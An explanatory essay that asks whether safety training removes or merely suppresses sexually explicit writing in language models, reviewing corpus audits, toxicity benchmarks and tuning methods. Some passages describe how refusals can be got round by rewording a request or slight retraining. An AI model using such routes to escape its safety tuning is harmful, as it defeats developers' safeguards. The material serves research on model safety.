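# Does Safety Training Remove Sexually Explicit Behaviour from Language Models or Only Suppress It?

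## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Large language models are neural networks that generate text. Developers train the ones behind chat assistants in two stages. They first train a network on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. They then train it on far less material to answer questions and refuse some requests, often including requests for sexually explicit writing.

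A common view is that safety training only hides sexually explicit behaviour that the untuned model shows by default. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, makes the more general claim that safety training often acts as a suppressive "wrapper" around capabilities that stay in the model. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) had earlier proposed the wrapper account for fine-tuning in general, based on small artificial tasks. Neither work is about sexual writing, and what holds for capabilities in general may not hold for this one.

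Explicit material means text that describes sexual acts graphically, not medical, educational or literary discussion of sex. The question concerns lawful material about adults. Sexual material involving minors is a separate, illegal category, and evidence about lawful writing does not support conclusions about it.

### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the network's weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. To generate text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Sampling settings affect how often the same model produces a rare kind of text. For example, a low "temperature" concentrates the draw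 on the most likely tokens. A base model continues whatever text it is given, even if that text is a request, so it may follow a question with more questions.

Supervised fine-tuning is usually the first step away from this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the standard description of the method. It explains how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good replies, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them on some 13,000 prompts. If a developer wants refusals, the examples can include them.

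Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. People compare several replies by the model to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they would prefer. The developers then adjust the language model so that its own replies earn a high reward. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, the goal is to find the model $\pi$ that maximises

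$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a reply and $r$ the reward. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model drifts from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed how to write the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities, so the model can be trained directly on pairs of replies, one preferred and one not. Each step makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the other, with larger updates for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. For a sexual request, the preferred reply might be a polite refusal and the other an explicit scene. The method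 specifies which outputs should become more likely, but not how the network should change internally to produce them.

The mathematics of this shared goal already gives a reason to expect suppression. The ideal solution is

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Training multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and an explicit reply earns one point less than a refusal. Its odds against the refusal then fall about 22,000-fold, which is a very large drop, but no finite reward takes them to zero. The argument has limits. Real training only approximates the ideal solution, and the formula treats each prompt separately, so it is silent on how the model will respond to prompts unlike any in the tuning data. It also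 says nothing about supervised fine-tuning, which has already shaped $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

### Four statements inside one claim

A safety-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further, by any of these methods, so that it refuses or avoids certain content. The common view about such models runs together four statements:

1. The training text contains explicit material.
2. The base model produces explicit material by default.
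3. Tuning leaves the capability to produce it in place.
4. Tuning does nothing more than suppress it.

The claim that safety training hides an ability to write explicit material needs different evidence from the claim that it hides a model's natural behaviour, and one can be true when the other is false. Suppose a base model continues 10,000 openings from recipes, news reports and product manuals, and writes something explicit twice. Given openings from erotic stories, it continues nine in ten of them explicitly. Its developers tune it to refuse, and a little further training later restores the nine-in-ten rate. The first claim is true of this model, because it kept the ability after tuning. The second is false, because the base model almost never wrote explicit material unless the opening came from an erotic story.

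The last two statements are also easy to confuse. If tuning only suppresses explicit behaviour, the capability must survive, but the capability could also survive tuning that does more. For example, tuning could leave a model able to write explicit scenes but make those scenes shorter or duller, or it could teach the model to tell a question about contraception from a request for erotica. Either change would go beyond suppression, so the claim that tuning only suppresses would be false if either occurred.

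A programming error shows how far tuning can move a model's defaults. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early work on RLHF, describes a bug that reversed the sign of both the reward and the drift penalty. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so with the signs reversed the model quickly came to write nothing else, however innocuous the opening. This kind of reinforcement learning rewards only text that the model itself samples, so the model must have been able to produce explicit text from early on. The episode doesn't show how often it did so before tuning, but the explicit default was a product of the training error.

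### Capability, propensity and default behaviour

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as a measurable behaviour whose average score, over a range of queries and prompt wordings, stays well above a baseline and holds up under small rewordings. It calls a capability latent if prompting or direct steering of the model can bring it out, and absent if the model would need explicit training to acquire it. An average score is a poor measure for safety-tuned models, because a model that refuses nineteen prompts in twenty scores badly regardless of what it can write. For this question, capability is better defined as what a model can produce under some input or after slight further training.

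That definition needs a minimum probability, because a model that samples at random gives almost any string of words some tiny chance, and on the loosest reading every model could write everything. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets such a threshold for reasoning tasks, where a model has the capability when its chance of success is high enough to rule out lucky guesses. Explicit writing has no correct answer to check, so a researcher has to decide what counts as a success, and that choice will affect the result.

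Propensity is how often a model produces something over a stated set of inputs. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) objects that the usual tests reduce a propensity to a single figure, which depends on the mix of situations tested, and that they often confuse propensity with capability or refusal. It also points out that more capability is always better for a task, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. An assistant fails if it won't explain a sexually transmitted infection, and it also fails if it answers a request for a wedding toast with erotica. Safety training on sexual content therefore aims for a propensity within a range, and a low rate of such content does not by itself show that the training succeeded.

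Default behaviour is a model's propensity on neutral inputs, meaning inputs that neither ask for nor suggest the behaviour in question. Neutral inputs are fairly easy to write for an assistant but harder for a base model, because the opening text it is given can suggest the behaviour without asking for it, as the first lines of a bedroom scene do.

### Suppression and removal

Safety training suppresses a behaviour if it makes the model less likely to produce it but leaves the capability in place. It removes the behaviour if the model loses the capability, so that regaining it takes about as much training as learning it for the first time.

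Research on "machine unlearning", which tries to make a trained model forget something, also distinguishes removal from suppression but defines them differently. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) uses removal for methods that aim to eliminate the influence of particular training data on a model's weights, and suppression for methods that act on outputs. Even if a developer eliminated that influence perfectly, the model might still be able to write the same kind of text because it learned how from other documents. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, adds that complete and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee. Defining removal by how much training a model needs to relearn a behaviour has the advantage that researchers can measure that amount.

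*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests whether unlearning removes facts from a model or only suppresses them. Deeb and Roger retrain the model on some of the facts it should have lost, then test it on others that nobody could guess from the first group. If the model recovers those other facts, its weights must still have held them. The same test is harder to interpret for explicit writing. Retraining on some erotic stories teaches a style that helps the model write others, so a quick return of the behaviour could reflect fast learning as well as surviving ability.

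Three cases illustrate the definitions. In the first, a tuned model refuses a request for an explicit scene, then writes a competent one when the user rewords the request. This is suppression, because the model has the capability but a low propensity to use it for one wording. Since both prompts asked for the scene, the case doesn't show what the model does by default.

A model that complies but writes the scene badly is harder to classify. Tuning may have damaged the ability, the base model may have written such scenes badly too, or the model may be partly refusing. A researcher would need to compare the model with its base model, and with its own writing on other subjects. Automatic graders give only weak evidence here. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, warn that fine-tuned models can answer safety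 prompts incoherently, and that automated safety judgements of incoherent text are unreliable. If the loss of quality is real and confined to explicit scenes, then tuning has partly removed the ability in that model, not only suppressed it.

The remaining case is a model that never saw explicit text but knows anatomy, romance and the ordinary verbs of touch, and can combine them. If it reliably writes explicit text on request, it has the capability. If it needs a little retraining first, it still has the capability under the definition above, which allows slight further training. This is a weakness in the definition, because a skill that is easy to learn from scratch will look the same as one that survived tuning, unless there is a model trained without explicit text to compare against.

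### Why a toxicity score is a poor stand-in

Much of the relevant research reports a toxicity score, a classifier's estimate that a text is rude, hateful or obscene, instead of measuring sexual content separately. The score combines sexual content with insults and slurs, so a lower score after tuning may mean that the model swears less but still writes about sex as before. An explicit scene in gentle language can also score lower than a crude joke with no sexual content.

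Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, also point out that labelling text only as safe or toxic groups educational pages with harmful ones. They tested Perspective API, a widely used scoring service, on pages from a hand-labelled set of 491 that covered five kinds of harm. It caught 51 per cent of the toxic pages, and 80 per cent of the pages it flagged were toxic. The set included harms the service was not built to detect, such as fraud and conspiracy theories, so the low catch rate does not show how well it detects sexual text. The researchers' own scheme is better because it separates clinical and educational material from graphic material. But its "toxic" sexual label covers sexual exploitation and content involving minors as well as ordinary pornography, so it cannot be used to count lawful adult material alone.

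Grading explicitness directly is better. *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (Lai, 2025) used twenty role-play requests at four levels, from romantic to graphic, and scored replies from 0 for complete refusal to 4 for direct or strongly implied sexual activity. It also included eight educational questions and four unrelated ones for comparison. The scale isolates sexual content, but five requests per level is a small sample, and a score at the bottom measures a model's willingness to produce such content, not its ability.

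### What each kind of evidence can test

Counts of explicit material in the training text can show only whether the material is there. Samples from base models can show whether the models write explicit material by default, provided the prompts are neutral. If a released tuned model writes explicit material under some inputs, that supports the claim that the capability survives tuning, but a refusal is not evidence that the capability is gone. Retraining experiments test whether the capability survives by measuring how much training is needed to bring it back. To distinguish surviving capability from fast learning, these experiments need a comparison with models trained on filtered data, which show what a model can do, and how quickly it learns, when it has never seen explicit text. Studies of model internals can test whether tuning does more than suppress the behaviour, because, as Barez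 and colleagues note, two models that behave identically may work quite differently inside.

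## How much sexual material training corpora contain

Most of the text in large training corpora comes from the web, usually through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected since 2007 and released in regular snapshots. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, about 81 per cent of them from Common Crawl. Audits of sexual material have therefore concentrated on this archive and two cleaned corpora made from it, C4 and FineWeb.

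### Two counts of web pages

*What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) searched 5,835,339 web pages for sexual terms, using a list drawn from adult websites. The pages came from 1 per cent of the files in the Common Crawl snapshot of November and December 2020, filtered by language. At least one term appeared on 2.36 per cent of the pages, three or more on 1.36 per cent, and ten or more on 0.73 per cent. This early count covers only vocabulary, so it can include pages that are not explicit, such as sex-education pages.

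Luccioni and Viviano also rated the pages for quality using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. They used a model trained on high-quality writing such as Wikipedia and split the pages into three equal groups by score. Ten or more sexual terms appeared on 0.08 per cent of the pages in the best group and 1.98 per cent in the worst, and about nine in ten of all such pages were in the worst group. Among pages with any listed term, half of those in the worst group had at least ten, compared with fewer than one in twenty in the best group. One sexual term on a page that resembles an encyclopedia article is weak evidence of pornography, and the 2.36 per cent figure includes many such pages.

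Mendu and colleagues classified pages with a language model instead of a word list. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb by whether they contained harmful material, neutral discussion of a sensitive subject, or neither. The table gives the shares for sexual content.

| Corpus | Harmful sexual pages | Neutral discussion of sex |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 2.2% | 0.5% |
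| C4 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| FineWeb | 0.9% | 1.4% |

In Common Crawl, harmful sexual pages outnumber neutral ones by more than four to one. In FineWeb, neutral pages are the majority, so a model that uses it is trained on more discussion of sex than pornography. The harmful category includes ordinary pornography, exploitation and material that is not explicit. Mendu and colleagues describe 52 per cent of the content in C4 and FineWeb as subtler, such as racy descriptions of people. If they mean 52 per cent of the harmful sexual pages, fewer than half of those pages are explicit.

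The labeller did better on sexual content than on any of the other four harms. Of the pages it flagged, 89 per cent deserved the flag (precision), and it caught 87 per cent of the pages it should have flagged (recall). But the hand-labelled test set of 491 pages had only 41 harmful sexual pages, so a single page changes the recall by more than two percentage points.

Those figures do not apply to the open web either. They imply four or five false alarms among the 450 other test pages, a rate of about 1 per cent. At that rate, the labeller would have wrongly flagged more pages in C4 than the 0.5 per cent it flagged in total. Its false-alarm rate on ordinary pages must therefore be lower, which is plausible because the test set leaned towards pages on sensitive topics. But Mendu and colleagues report no error rate for randomly drawn pages, so the low shares for C4 and FineWeb are less certain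 than the figure for Common Crawl.

The paper's prose and its table also disagree in three places:

- In the prose, C4 and FineWeb retain 0.45 and 0.29 per cent of toxic content, a pair that matches no column of the table.
- The prose puts explicit pornography at 78 per cent of all toxic content in Common Crawl, but in the table sexual content of every kind is 2.2 points out of 4.1, or 54 per cent.
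- According to the prose, neutral pages are more common in C4 and FineWeb than in Common Crawl for every subject except sex. The table shows them nearly three times as common in FineWeb for sex as well.

The 78 per cent figure would make sense as a share of the harmful sexual pages alone, which would mean explicit pornography makes up about 1.7 per cent of Common Crawl. The table is probably more reliable, since its totals match those in the text.

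Despite these problems, the two audits both estimated that sexual pages make up about 1 to 2 per cent of Common Crawl, even though one used a word list and the other a language model, on different samples.

### How far the detector changes the total

That agreement is partly luck, because totals can vary widely with the method. Luccioni and Viviano compared three hate speech detectors, which flagged between 4 and 6.4 per cent of pages but picked out different kinds of text. One flagged many pornographic pages that mentioned violence against ethnic groups. They found no second method for detecting sexual text to compare with their word list.

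In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) searched ten corpora for toxic language with a classifier trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter, and with a lexicon of offensive terms. Both methods measure toxicity in general, so neither shows how much of the text is sexual.

The classifier flagged 10.52 per cent of the documents in S2ORC, a corpus of scientific papers, and only 5.75 per cent of the web pages in C4. Taken at face value, science is nearly twice as toxic as the web. Much of the reason is the counting rule. The classifier scored sentences one at a time, and a single flagged sentence marked the whole document as toxic. The median document has 4,538 tokens in S2ORC and 227 in C4, so a paper offers about twenty times as many chances for a false alarm. If the classifier flags any one sentence with probability $q$, independently of the others, it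 flags a document of $n$ sentences with probability

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

Suppose sentences are about equally long in both corpora and every document has the median length. The two percentages then imply that $q$ is about ten times higher in C4 than in the papers, so counting by sentence would reverse the ranking.

The lexicon matched 16.55 per cent of the scientific papers but only 0.01 per cent of C4. C4's makers had already deleted every page that contained a word from a similar list, so the lexicon found almost nothing there, while the classifier still flagged one page in seventeen. Word lists are therefore a poor way to audit a corpus that has already been filtered with one.

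### What filters miss and what they wrongly remove

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines the filter behind C4, a corpus drawn from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. The filter deleted every page that contained even one word from a public list of obscene words. This cut the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million (about 8 per cent) and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (21 per cent). The deleted pages averaged some 1,400 tokens, against about 430 for those that stayed, probably because a longer page is more likely to include a listed word.

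Most of what the list removed was not sexual. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 deleted pages by vocabulary, and only 31 per cent fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The list also removed a disproportionate share of text in African American English and of text about gay and lesbian people. Dodge and colleagues read samples of pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22 and 36 per cent respectively were neither offensive nor sexual.

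These figures also give a third estimate of how common sexual pages are. If 31 per cent of the 30 million deleted pages were sexual, that is about 9 million pages, or 2.4 per cent of those that reached the filter. The estimate is rough, since the sexual groups will contain some innocent pages and the list will have missed some sexual ones, but it is close to the figures from the two audits of Common Crawl.

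A word list misses explicit writing that avoids the listed words, which may partly explain why Mendu and colleagues still found harmful sexual content in 0.5 per cent of C4's pages.

Filtering by web address doesn't require judging a page's words. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) introduces OSCAR 22.01, a multilingual corpus that relies on a list of about 3.7 million adult addresses that schools use to control internet access. People and automated tools update the list two or three times a week. It covers whole sites, including some social networks where only part of the content is sexual, so it can catch harmless posts. It will miss sites too new to be listed and erotic stories on general-purpose blogs.

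Filtering web pages by address or vocabulary can remove text that isn't sexually explicit. *Going over FineWeb with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) reports a search of German web text for a vulgar phrase meaning "shut up". One of the top results came from a site with a pornographic name, but the retrieved text was only about the phrase. A filter by address would probably remove that page as pornography, and a filter by vocabulary might remove it as obscene.

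Quality scores remove a lot of pornography even though they aren't designed to detect it. In Luccioni and Viviano's sample, dropping the worst third of pages by perplexity would reduce the share with ten or more sexual terms from 0.73 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, but most of the discarded pages would have no sexual content. Developers don't always filter this way. The researchers who devised this scoring method kept the low-scoring pages because some could still be useful, and Soldaini and colleagues preferred simple rules about punctuation, repetition and length. A quality score is also likely to miss well-written erotica, because it measures how predictable the prose is, not what it describes.

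Trained classifiers can in principle filter text by its meaning. For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues trained one classifier for hate and another for "NSFW" (not safe for work) text, using a public dataset of comments labelled for toxicity. They ran both on every sentence from Common Crawl and deleted the sentences that scored above a threshold. A threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5 and 7.3 per cent of the text, while 0.0004 removed between 29.1 and 34.9 per cent. Small models trained on the more strictly filtered text generally scored better on standard tests, but Soldaini and colleagues chose the 0.4 threshold because they needed enough text to reach their target size.

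These percentages include hate speech as well as sexual content. If about 2 per cent of pages are sexual and about 5 per cent are hateful, a filter that deletes a third of the web must be removing mostly harmless sentences. The looser setting may instead miss explicit scenes in stories, particularly those without insults or swearing, because the classifier learned from online comments. Deleting single sentences also leaves the rest of the page in the corpus, including the build-up to an explicit scene.

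Mendu and colleagues built HarmFormer, a classifier for whole pages, which reached a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.88 on harmful sexual pages. GPT-4o labelled the test pages, so although these scores look better than GPT-4o's, they mostly measure how well HarmFormer imitates GPT-4o, including its mistakes. HarmFormer reads at most 1,024 tokens, so it can miss an explicit passage late in a long story.

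### Forums, books and fan fiction

The audits so far cover web pages, but corpora also draw on other sources. Dolma includes 377 million documents from the discussion site Reddit. Soldaini and colleagues left out posts that their authors had marked as adults-only, and everything from 26,123 forums that were banned or known for sexual content, including any where more than a tenth of the posts had an NSFW tag. Excluding whole forums is much blunter than scoring sentences, because it also discards ordinary conversation, but it probably removes amateur erotica more thoroughly.

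Books make up 0.2 per cent of Dolma, or 6 billion tokens, and come from about 56,000 public-domain works in Project Gutenberg. The Pile and RedPajama, two widely used open corpora, include Books3, a collection which contains copyrighted books and which Soldaini and colleagues avoided because of copyright lawsuits.

None of these audits reports how much sexual content the books contain, and the web percentages can't be used to estimate it. A count of documents gives a novel the same weight as a page of advertisements, though the novel may be hundreds of times longer. The audits also don't separate commercial pornography on the web from fan fiction, which readers write about characters from existing works, so they can't show how much of the sexual material is narrative. Narrative is likely to matter more than lists of video titles for a model's ability to write explicit scenes.

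### What developers disclose

Audits of public corpora don't reveal what a particular commercial model was trained on, because its developer can filter a corpus again before training or add private data. Soldaini and colleagues complained in 2024 that the developers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude had disclosed little or nothing about their training data. The developers of Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen released their models openly but published neither the data nor enough detail to reconstruct it.

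Dolma's developers published the corpus, the filtering software, the thresholds and the list of excluded forums, so anyone can check what they kept. Without such details, a statement that a developer "filtered adult content" would be much less informative, because with Dolma's own classifiers it could mean deleting a twentieth of the text or a third.

Altemir Marinas and colleagues built a searchable index of 1.5 terabytes of web text in French, German, Italian and Swiss German, which the SwissAI project had filtered to train its own language model. They point out that earlier audits relied on small samples, which can miss rare clusters of harmful pages. The index lets researchers search the whole corpus for them. Their first searches looked for slurs, obscene words and misinformation topics, but they did not estimate the share of sexual pages. They also argue that knowing the training data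 matters most for models whose weights are public, because the developer can't filter what other people generate with them.

### From a share of pages to an amount of text

A share below 1 per cent can still be a great deal of text. Mendu and colleagues found that 0.9 per cent of pages in FineWeb were harmful sexual ones. At that rate, such pages in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would contain 135 billion tokens, if they were of average length. That is nearly as much text as the whole of C4, and about thirty times as much as Dolma takes from Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

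The result depends heavily on the assumption about length. If a fraction $p$ of pages is sexual, and those pages are on average $r$ times as long as the others, their share of the tokens is

$$\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)}$$

The pages that C4's word list removed were about 3.3 times as long as the ones it kept. Applying that ratio raises the estimate from 135 billion tokens to around 430 billion, which is probably too high because the word list was more likely to remove long pages whatever their subject. If sexual pages are only half as long as others, the estimate falls to 68 billion. Some certainly contain very little text. In RedPajama, Elazar and colleagues found a cluster of documents, nearly 0.01 per cent of the corpus, that seemed to consist of usernames or titles associated with pornography. If fewer than half of the flagged pages are explicit, the original 135 billion drops below 70 billion.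 All of these estimates are at least in the tens of billions of tokens, though an unknown share will be duplicates and advertising.

That amount is probably enough to teach a model the genre. A model learns how an explicit scene continues mainly from other explicit scenes, and recipes and news reports interfere little because they rarely begin the same way. The model can learn grammar, dialogue and anatomy from the rest of the corpus, so it needs the explicit pages only for what is particular to them. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply about 0.14 per cent of Dolma's tokens, yet language models trained on similar mixtures can imitate an encyclopedia entry. This comparison is loose, because developers may repeat encyclopedia text during training and other websites copy it.

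A model may be able to produce sexual material without any in its training corpus. Luccioni and Viviano raise the possibility that a model could combine several harmless examples into undesirable text, which would limit what any filter can achieve.

None of this predicts how often a model will write explicit text. The share of explicit text in a corpus is an average over all the contexts in which text appears:

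$$P(\text{explicit}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{explicit}\mid c)$$

Here $c$ is the preceding text. A count of sexual material in the corpus estimates only the left-hand side, and the same total is compatible with very different probabilities of sexual text after a recipe and after the opening of an erotic story. Whoever writes the prompt chooses $c$, so the corpus average has little bearing on the output.

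Even with an empty prompt, the model would produce sexual material at the rate counted in the corpus only if it had learned the corpus perfectly, the developer had used every source in its original proportion, and the sampling settings left the probabilities unchanged. Measuring what models write requires sampling from them, which Mendu and colleagues did separately with six base models.

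## What base models write

A base model continues whatever text it receives, so how often it writes explicit material depends on the prompt. The claim that base models write such material by default overlooks this dependence. Like the corpus average, a model's overall rate is an average across kinds of context, weighted by how common each kind is. Training determines the rate for each kind of context, but whoever samples from the model chooses the mix, so two researchers can correctly report very different rates for the same model.

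Even an empty prompt is a context that affects what a base model writes. It is usually just a start-of-document marker, so the model writes the kind of text that documents begin with. Explicit scenes tend to come some way into a story, so short samples from an empty prompt would miss most of them even if the model had learned its training corpus perfectly.

Tuned models come closer than base models to having default topics. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes an experiment with eight prompts that left the topic open. The researchers sampled 50 completions of each prompt from a base model and 50 from its tuned version, and recorded the topic of each completion. In every subject area, the tuned model mostly wrote about a few topics, while the base model wrote about many. When the researchers started the reply on a particular topic, the base model's range narrowed. None of the prompts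 concerned sex, but the result suggests that what a base model writes depends heavily on the text it is given.

### An early test of toxicity

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, ran the best-known early test of what base models write, though it is now mostly of historical interest because the newest model in it is GPT-3. They took sentences from a public collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and scored their toxicity with Perspective API. They drew 25,000 sentences from each of four bands of toxicity, cut every sentence in half and gave the first halves, about twelve tokens long on average, to five models. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each one. A text counted as toxic if it scored at least 0.5.

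When GPT-2 wrote 25 continuations of each opening, at least one was toxic for 48 per cent of the non-toxic openings and 88 per cent of the toxic ones. With no opening, the figure was 33 per cent. The other models had similar rates, at 44 to 60 per cent for non-toxic openings and 82 to 90 per cent for toxic ones.

These percentages are easy to misread, because each one is the chance of a single toxic text among 25. If $q$ is the chance that one sample is toxic, then for GPT-2 without an opening

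$$1-(1-q)^{25} = 0.33$$

which makes $q$ about 1.6 per cent. For non-toxic openings the same calculation gives 2.6 per cent, and for toxic ones 8.1 per cent. The last two are minimum values for the average, because some openings provoke toxic text far more often than others. So GPT-2 wrote non-toxic text most of the time in all three conditions, unless the average for toxic openings was far above its minimum.

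The non-toxic openings weren't neutral either. About half the sentences in the set were toxic as a whole, but only 21,744 of the 99,016 openings were, so more than a third of the non-toxic openings must be the first half of a toxic sentence. Gehman and colleagues found that the non-toxic openings that led every model to write something highly toxic often contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". A model that completes such a phrase with an insult may be predicting the original sentence correctly.

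Two of the five models were the same network, CTRL, sampled in two contexts. CTRL was trained on documents labelled by source, and Gehman and colleagues sampled it once with the label for web links and once with the label for Wikipedia. When the prompt was only the label, the Wikipedia version was significantly less toxic. When the prompt also included a non-toxic half-sentence from the web, most of the label's effect disappeared, leaving 44 per cent for the Wikipedia version against 50 per cent for the web version.

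The study used a toxicity score, so it doesn't show how much of this text was sexual. GPT-2 would also have been an odd choice for measuring that, because OpenAI had left pages linked from sexually explicit Reddit forums out of its training data. Even in 2019, then, a well-known base model had not learned from an unfiltered sample of the web. The toxicity scores were also imperfect, as the researchers' own judgements on 100 texts by GPT-2 agreed with Perspective API's 80 per cent of the time.

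### Sexual openings and sexual continuations

A later benchmark, HAVOC, gives separate results for sexual content. Mendu and colleagues built it from 10,376 passages on web pages that their labeller had sorted by type of harm. They automatically split each passage at the point judged most likely to lead a model into harmful text. Six models (three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, two of Meta's Llama 3.2, and Mistral 7B) then continued the first part of each passage for 200 tokens. The labeller classified each first part together with its continuation, and a harmful label counted as a "leak".

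The paper classifies leaks by the opening they follow. A neutral leak follows an opening the labeller considered safe, and a provocative leak follows one that was already harmful. A passive leak follows an opening that was either safe or a neutral discussion of a sensitive subject. The table gives the average rates for the six models, in per cent.

| Type of harm | Neutral | Passive | Provocative | All openings |
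|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 1.35 | 10.73 | 79.94 | 7.97 |
| Hate and violence | 0.98 | 7.27 | 64.82 | 3.73 |
| Ideological | 1.77 | 13.71 | 60.54 | 5.51 |
| Illegal activity | 2.03 | 10.49 | 73.80 | 5.53 |
| Self-inflicted | 2.48 | 14.77 | 71.98 | 6.33 |

Mendu and colleagues call sexual content the most problematic of the five harms, which is true after harmful openings and over the benchmark as a whole. After safe openings, it ranks fourth. The rate of sexual leaks after safe openings was 1.35 per cent, too low to support the claim that base models write explicit material by default. The models were about 59 times as likely to produce a sexual leak after a harmful sexual opening as after a safe one, the second-widest such gap after hate and violence.

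The rates need some care, because the paper does not report how many openings each one is based on, and its definitions do not match its figures. Under the definitions, a harmful opening can only lead to a provocative leak and any other opening can only lead to a passive one, so the rate over all openings should fall between the provocative and passive rates. For sexual content it is 7.97 per cent, which is lower than both, and the same is true of the other four harms. The figures are consistent if "passive" covers only openings that discuss the subject neutrally, and "neutral" covers openings that have nothing to do with it. On that reading, about 6 to 8 per cent of the openings were already sexually harmful, provided that no more than a fifth were neutral discussions of sex.

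Even the openings unrelated to sex in this benchmark come from passages that were chosen for their connection to some kind of harm and cut where a harmful continuation seemed most likely. The openings of ordinary texts, such as recipes and news reports, would probably lead to sexual text less than 1.35 per cent of the time.

The provocative rate is also inflated, though for another reason. If an opening is already labelled harmful, the full text usually will be too, so a model can "leak" by adding 200 tokens of irrelevant text. The 79.94 per cent figure therefore partly measures how rarely a continuation changed the label. One published example, from a different type of harm, shows how little a continuation may need to add. The opening claims that microwaves cause cancer, and the labeller classed it as neutral discussion. Gemma added an irrelevant sentence about European women being reserved,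 and the labeller then marked the whole text as harmful.

HAVOC also used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. This gives one continuation per opening and can badly distort the rate of a rare behaviour. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of turning explicit after every opening, and a single token determines whether it does. Ordinary sampling would produce explicit text in a tenth of the outputs, but greedy decoding would produce none. If the chance were 60 per cent, greedy decoding would produce explicit text every time.

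There is also some doubt about whether the models were base models. Mendu and colleagues state that they used "base pretrained models" through Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, but they do not name the exact versions. According to the page for Ollama's *mistral:7b*, the plain command runs the instruction-tuned version, and the base model is a separate "text" version. Ollama also separates the two for Llama 3.2, as the listing for Ollama's *llama3.2:1b text q6 K* shows. If the researchers used the plain commands, HAVOC measured tuned models. The published examples read more like continuations of a web page than an assistant's replies, which suggests base models, but they all come from Gemma.

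### How the mix of openings sets the total

With these cautions, the rates can show how much the answer depends on the prompts. Suppose that 2 per cent of openings are explicit and the rest are neutral, and treat HAVOC's sexual leaks as if all of them were explicit. Weighting each rate by its share of the openings gives

$$0.02 \times 79.94\% + 0.98 \times 1.35\% \approx 2.9\%$$

so about 97 outputs in 100 would contain nothing explicit. More than half of the explicit outputs would come from the 2 per cent of openings that were explicit to begin with.

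The table repeats the calculation for other mixes. Because HAVOC's neutral openings are probably riskier than ordinary text, the last column assumes a rate of 0.1 per cent for them instead. That figure is illustrative, and no one has measured it.

| Share of openings that are explicit | Explicit outputs at HAVOC's rates | Explicit outputs if neutral openings lead to them 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
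| 0% | 1.35% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 8.1% |
| 50% | 40.6% | 40.0% |

Every row describes the same model. On a site for erotic fiction, where half the openings might be explicit, it would write explicit text four times in ten. A company that used it to complete product descriptions would rarely see such text, and might never see it in a small trial. The rate for neutral openings, which nobody has measured well, strongly affects the total when few openings are explicit but hardly matters when many are.

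Openings that merely discuss sex raise the overall rate moderately, from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent if they make up 10 per cent of the mix, with 2 per cent explicit and 88 per cent neutral. HAVOC's own rate of 7.97 per cent over all openings is also a weighted average, so it depends on the mix its designers chose as well as the models they tested.

### Base models that refuse

Most people give language models requests rather than openings from web pages, and base models do not always comply. In 2024, researchers gave three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. On average, the base models refused 48 per cent of the instructions, while their chat versions refused 90 per cent.

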